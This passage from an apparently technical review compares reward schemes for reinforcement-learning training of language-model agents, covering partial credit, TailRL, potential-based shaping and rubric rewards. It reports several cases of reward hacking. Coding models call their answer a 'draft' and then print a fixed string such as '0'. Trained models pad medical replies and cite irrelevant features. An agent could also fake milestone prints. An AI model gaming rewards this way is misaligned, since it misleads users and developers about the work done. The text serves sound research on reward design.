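The pass-fail update made the model worse in four of the five runs, while the graded update made it better in four. Rounding the graded reward to three levels kept 96% of its advantage over the pass-fail reward. Most of the benefit therefore came from distinguishing between failures, not from measuring progress precisely.

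Groups in which every attempt failed explain why the model learned little from the pass-fail reward, but not why the reward did harm. The harm may have come from the limit the researchers put on the size of each update. Updates reached that limit under every reward, so the pass-fail update was as large as the others even though fewer groups contributed to it, and more of it may have been noise.

Zhou and colleagues limited the experiment to one update because after that each model would collect different attempts, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the reward. The result therefore doesn't show that pass-fail training would stay harmful over hundreds of updates, and it often worked well in the experiments described earlier. The estimated gap of 0.079 between the two rewards is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.149.

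In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs for Kaggle competitions. A program could fail at any point from loading the data to saving its predictions. If it produced no valid submission, its reward started at −10 and rose by 0.1 for each milestone it reached, such as loading the data or training a model. A valid submission earned its competition score, generally between −1 and 1. On the three competitions for which they report the comparison, average scores rose faster with milestone credit than without it. Runs that never produced a valid submission were also more common without it.

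With five milestones, an unfinished program can earn at most about −9.5, so the agent gains far more by finishing than by collecting milestones. On Sijwali and Saha's scale, by contrast, printing anything already earns 0.6 out of 1. Their results are too limited to show whether this did harm, because they tested each model on 20 problems, only one program passed any tests, and they had no matching run with a pass-fail reward.

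### How much a half-finished attempt should earn

A developer could also keep a pass-fail reward and lower the standard, so that an attempt passes if it scores at least 0.5. More attempts then pass, but scoring above 0.5 earns no extra reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with such a cutoff can do well at the chosen level and still do poorly at higher ones.

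Averaging the full scores avoids the cutoff but has its own weakness. Suppose four of eight attempts score 0, three score 0.5 and one scores 1. The table shows their advantages without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Attempts scoring 0 | Attempts scoring 0.5 | Attempt scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a full success counts | −0.13 | −0.13 | +0.88 |
| Everything from 0.5 up counts | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
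| Full score | −0.31 | +0.19 | +0.69 |
| TailRL | −0.13 | 0 | +0.50 |

With the full score, the three half-finished attempts together get almost as much positive weight (0.56) as the complete one (0.69). If they share an approach that can never score above 0.5, training reinforces that approach even though it can't complete the task.

TailRL, the method that Ramasubramanian and colleagues propose, spreads one unit of credit evenly over all cutoffs between 0 and 1, and divides the credit at each cutoff equally among the attempts that score above it. Four attempts share the half of the credit that lies below 0.5, so each gets 0.5/4 = 0.125. The best attempt gets all of the remaining 0.5. After subtracting the group average of 0.125, the three half-finished attempts have an advantage of zero. If the best attempt had also scored 0.5, all four would have a small positive advantage, so the model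 could still learn from partial progress.

The difference between GRPO and TailRL matters most when a safe, mediocre result is easy to find. In one experiment, models had to make programs run faster. The model trained with GRPO ended up copying the original program, while the best of 1,024 attempts by the model trained with TailRL ran 7.7 times as fast as the original. That speedup comes from the best attempt, so it is a poor guide to what a single run would produce.

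### Credit that is too easy to earn

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues considered partial credit for their programming models and decided against it. In two trial runs on Lua, a program that passed every test received a reward of 1, and a program that finished without an error but gave the wrong output received 0.2. During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full passes. The models often described their answer as a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string, such as "0".

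| Training | Held-out problems from the same source | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| With partial credit, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| With partial credit, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

These scores count only full passes. The drop on the held-out problems is large, but the drop on the separate benchmark is less certain because two other pass-fail runs with the same settings scored 19.9% and 21.6% there.

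Some arithmetic shows why a fixed string can be the better choice. Let p be the chance that a real attempt passes and c the chance that it crashes or runs out of time. The attempt earns p + 0.2(1 − p − c) on average, while printing "0" always earns 0.2. The real attempt is better only if

p > c/4.

A model that solves 5% of the problems therefore scores higher by printing "0" if more than a fifth of its programs crash. On Sijwali and Saha's scale, where a crash earns 0.2 and any output earns 0.6, the same calculation shows that real attempts score higher than printing "0" only if they pass more often than they crash (p > c). This ignores programs that pass only some of the tests.

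Reducing the credit doesn't reliably solve this. As with length penalties, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a small credit counts as much as a large one when no attempt in the group passes. Once every attempt prints "0", the group no longer affects training.

A reward based on the share of tests passed is harder to exploit, but exploiting it is still possible. One problem in *Agnostics* asks whether a number is non-prime, and its two tests use the inputs 2 and 10. A program that always prints "True" would pass the test for 10 and earn 0.5.

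The "draft" label is also slightly misleading. It presents an empty program as unfinished work, so a user who trusts the label may expect a partial solution.

### Pass-fail against a five-part reward in physics

In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems with diagrams, using either a pass-fail reward or a five-part reward. The five-part reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.10 for putting an answer in the required box, 0.15 for recognizable units and 0.20 for a well-formed fraction in the working. It deducts 0.25 if the answer violates a conservation law, and the total can't exceed 1.

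In one worked example, the correct answer is 19.6 newtons:

| Attempt | Pass-fail | Five-part |
|---|---|---|
| 19.6, with any working | 1 | 1 |
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0 | 0.45 |
| 19.8, with units but no fraction | 0 | 0.25 |
| No final answer | 0 | 0 |

Because the reward is capped, all correct answers earn the same, so its extra parts mostly affect how wrong answers rank. In this case, they rank an answer that is far off but has tidy working above one that is nearly right. When every attempt in a group is wrong, the model can learn only from that ranking.

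After the same number of training steps, the pass-fail model did better on three of four open-ended benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Pass-fail | Five-part |
|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysUniBench | 37.0% | 37.7% |

This comparison uses one run per reward. The gap on PhysReason is the least reliable, because two other pass-fail runs scored about 11 points higher on that benchmark than this one did. That gap also depends on the judge. When a more lenient language model graded the answers, the five-part model scored about 54% and the pass-fail model 52%, which Yang attributes to well-formatted near misses. The gap on PhysOlym-A is more convincing, since pass-fail runs varied much less there.

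Yang's result is compatible with the one from the simulated shop. Yang removed problems that the model always or never solved, which left out the tasks where partial credit should help most. The two rewards also measure different things. A correct change to the shop's database is part of the finished task, but a model can write a well-formed fraction without understanding the physics. Partial credit is safer when an agent can earn it only by doing work that the full task requires.

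An agent that earns partial credit must not control how its progress is measured. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang tracked milestones with print statements, such as one that reports when the data has loaded. A separate copy of the model, which they did not train, inserted these statements into the agent's program. If the agent had inserted them itself, it could have printed "loaded data" without loading anything. The separation probably doesn't remove this risk completely, because the checker searches everything the program prints, including the agent's own messages.

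### Scores for individual steps

Step scores are meant to reward the useful parts of an attempt instead of giving every token the same advantage, but it is hard to tell which steps were useful. To exchange an item in the simulated shop, the agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product before it changes the database. Successful attempts typically need five to eight tool calls. Lookups don't change the database, so in 98% of attempts all the measurable progress happens in one turn.

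Zhou and colleagues tested giving each turn credit according to this measured progress. They kept the graded reward for the whole attempt and changed only how they divided it among the turns.

| Distribution of credit | Test score |
|---|---|
| The same for every turn | 0.563 |
| Concentrated on turns with measured progress | 0.510 |
| Concentrated on random turns | 0.513 |

Concentrating credit on turns that made measured progress worked no better than concentrating it on random turns, though the random version had four runs instead of five. Both did worse than crediting every turn equally, probably because they leave most of the necessary steps without credit. Equal credit reinforces some pointless steps, but it also reinforces every lookup that the final change depended on.

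In a simplified simulation, concentrated credit did better only when the checker could judge more than about 80% of the necessary steps. Zhou and colleagues estimate that share at 12% to 20% for the shop. A language model that judges each step could raise the share, but its mistakes would become part of the reward.

### Taking back credit when progress is undone

Step rewards can also encourage an agent to make progress, undo it and make it again. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described an agent on a simulated bicycle that earned a reward whenever it moved towards its destination. It received no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

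Their remedy is potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to each state of the task. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the agent simply earns the change in potential.

Suppose a coding agent starts with four of ten tests passing, and Φ is the share of tests that pass. The agent repairs a function, undoes the repair, repairs it again and submits.

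| Step | Tests passing | Reward for gains only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 4 → 7 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Undo the repair | 7 → 4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Repair again | 4 → 7 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Submit | 7 → end | 0 | −0.7 |
| Total | | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Each further loop adds 0.3 when only gains are rewarded, but nothing under the potential-based reward. The last step subtracts the remaining 0.7 because the potential must be zero at the end. The total potential-based reward is therefore always minus the starting potential, here −0.4, whatever the agent does in between. Every attempt gets the same amount on top of the pass-fail reward, so the best strategy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that this holds for any Φ, even a poor one.

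The proof requires the potential to depend only on the current state, the extra reward to be a difference between potentials with the same γ that training uses, and the potential to return to zero when an attempt ends. The result also concerns the best possible strategy, not the one that limited training finds.

Step scores for language models rarely meet these conditions. A judge typically rates how good each step looks, not how much the state has improved since the previous step. If each plausible step earns 0.8 and the developer adds up the scores, ten steps earn 8 and five steps earn 4, so the agent can raise its score by splitting the same work into more steps. Developers also usually let a failed attempt keep its credit at the end, since the purpose of partial credit is to reward unfinished work.

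Meeting the conditions would remove most of the benefit under ordinary GRPO, because each attempt gets one advantage based on its total reward. If all eight attempts start with four tests passing and all eight fail, each gets a total of −0.4, and every advantage is still zero. Potential-based shaping can speed up methods that learn from each step separately, but it gives GRPO no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. To provide one, a reward has to rank some failures above others, and then there is no guarantee that finishing the task remains the best strategy.

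### When partial credit causes more padding

Rubrics are especially likely to encourage padding because most criteria give credit for including something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with rubrics. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including content, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as false statements.

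During training, the average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for content a reply should include, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for faults it should avoid. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any reply.

Three strong language models then compared replies from before and after training. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on about 86% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on about 78%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

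| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These results come from training with a fairly accurate grader, so the grader's mistakes can't explain most of the decline. With a weaker grader, replies grew to about four times their original length. That grader also gave credit for more and more criteria that the replies didn't meet. All three strong models rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end.

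Factual correctness seems to have dropped largely because the replies made more claims. As a model met more of the criteria for included content on a given prompt, its replies contained more claims and more false ones, but the share that were false hardly changed.

A rubric can also penalize only the first error. Suppose 3.6% of the reward depends on a reply having no false statements, and an extra claim has a 10% chance of meeting another criterion worth 4% and a 20% chance of being false. In a reply without errors, including the claim has an expected gain of 0.004 and an expected loss of 0.0072, so the model earns more on average by leaving it out. If the reply already contains an error, the 3.6% is already lost, so the model earns more on average by including the claim.

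Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational. They didn't train a model with a more balanced rubric, and they had no pass-fail reward to compare with, so the study can't show how much of the growth came from the rubric's weights.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. The paper's 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target. The policy is a program, so the researchers can calculate exactly which features determined the decision. An explanation should cite those features and no others.

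They trained the model with several rewards and scored every version with the exact measure, an F1 score for the cited features with points deducted for overlong answers and wrong decisions. The untrained model scored 0.731. Where the table shows two numbers for a result, each comes from a separate run.

| Reward | Exact score after training | Features cited | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measure | 0.838 and 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9 and 4.0 → 3.8 | 65 → 54 and 67 → 50 |
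| Correct decision only (pass-fail) | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 73 → 54 |
| Recall of the relevant features | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 70 → 60 |
| Whether the cited features suffice | 0.667 and 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5 and 5.1 → 8.6 | 65 → 57 and 68 → 58 |

The last two rewards do not penalize irrelevant features. If three features determine a decision, a list of eight that includes those three also determines it. Such a list gets full marks for recall, but its precision is 3/8 and its F1 score is about 0.55. The model learned to cite more features, which made its explanations less faithful because a reader could no longer tell which features had mattered.

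The padding consisted of extra citations, and the explanations became shorter at the same time, so a length penalty would probably have missed the padding. A developer has to measure excess in whatever unit the reward counts, such as claims, citations or tool calls.

The pass-fail reward didn't cause this padding, but it taught the model almost nothing about explaining its decisions. Nearly every attempt soon gave the right decision, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. Partial credit can cause more padding than a pass-fail reward when it rewards coverage and doesn't penalize excess, because an extra citation can raise a recall reward but never lower it, and has no effect on a pass-fail reward.

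The evidence that rewarding sufficient features does harm is stronger than the evidence for how much. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the training with other software and models, this reward led to a lower exact score than training on the exact measure in all ten runs. The loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. In one of these repetitions, the pass-fail reward lowered the score as much as the reward for sufficient features did.

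The exact measure is also a form of partial credit, and it reduced the number of citations. Like the F1 reward in *ASTRA*, it includes a precision term. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding such a term to any reward for coverage, and testing a reward before training by using it to score pairs of good and bad explanations. The reward for sufficient features scored the worse explanation higher in 21% of pairs, which exposed the flaw before the model had learned to exploit it.

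A score that includes precision can still penalize irrelevant citations too little. On a set of real access policies, the model that had learned to cite nearly everything had the highest F1 score of all the versions tested (0.779), although its precision was tied for the lowest. Its high recall (0.965) more than offset the irrelevant citations. Where most of the available items are relevant, a developer who wants concise answers has to give precision more weight than F1 does, or report it separately.
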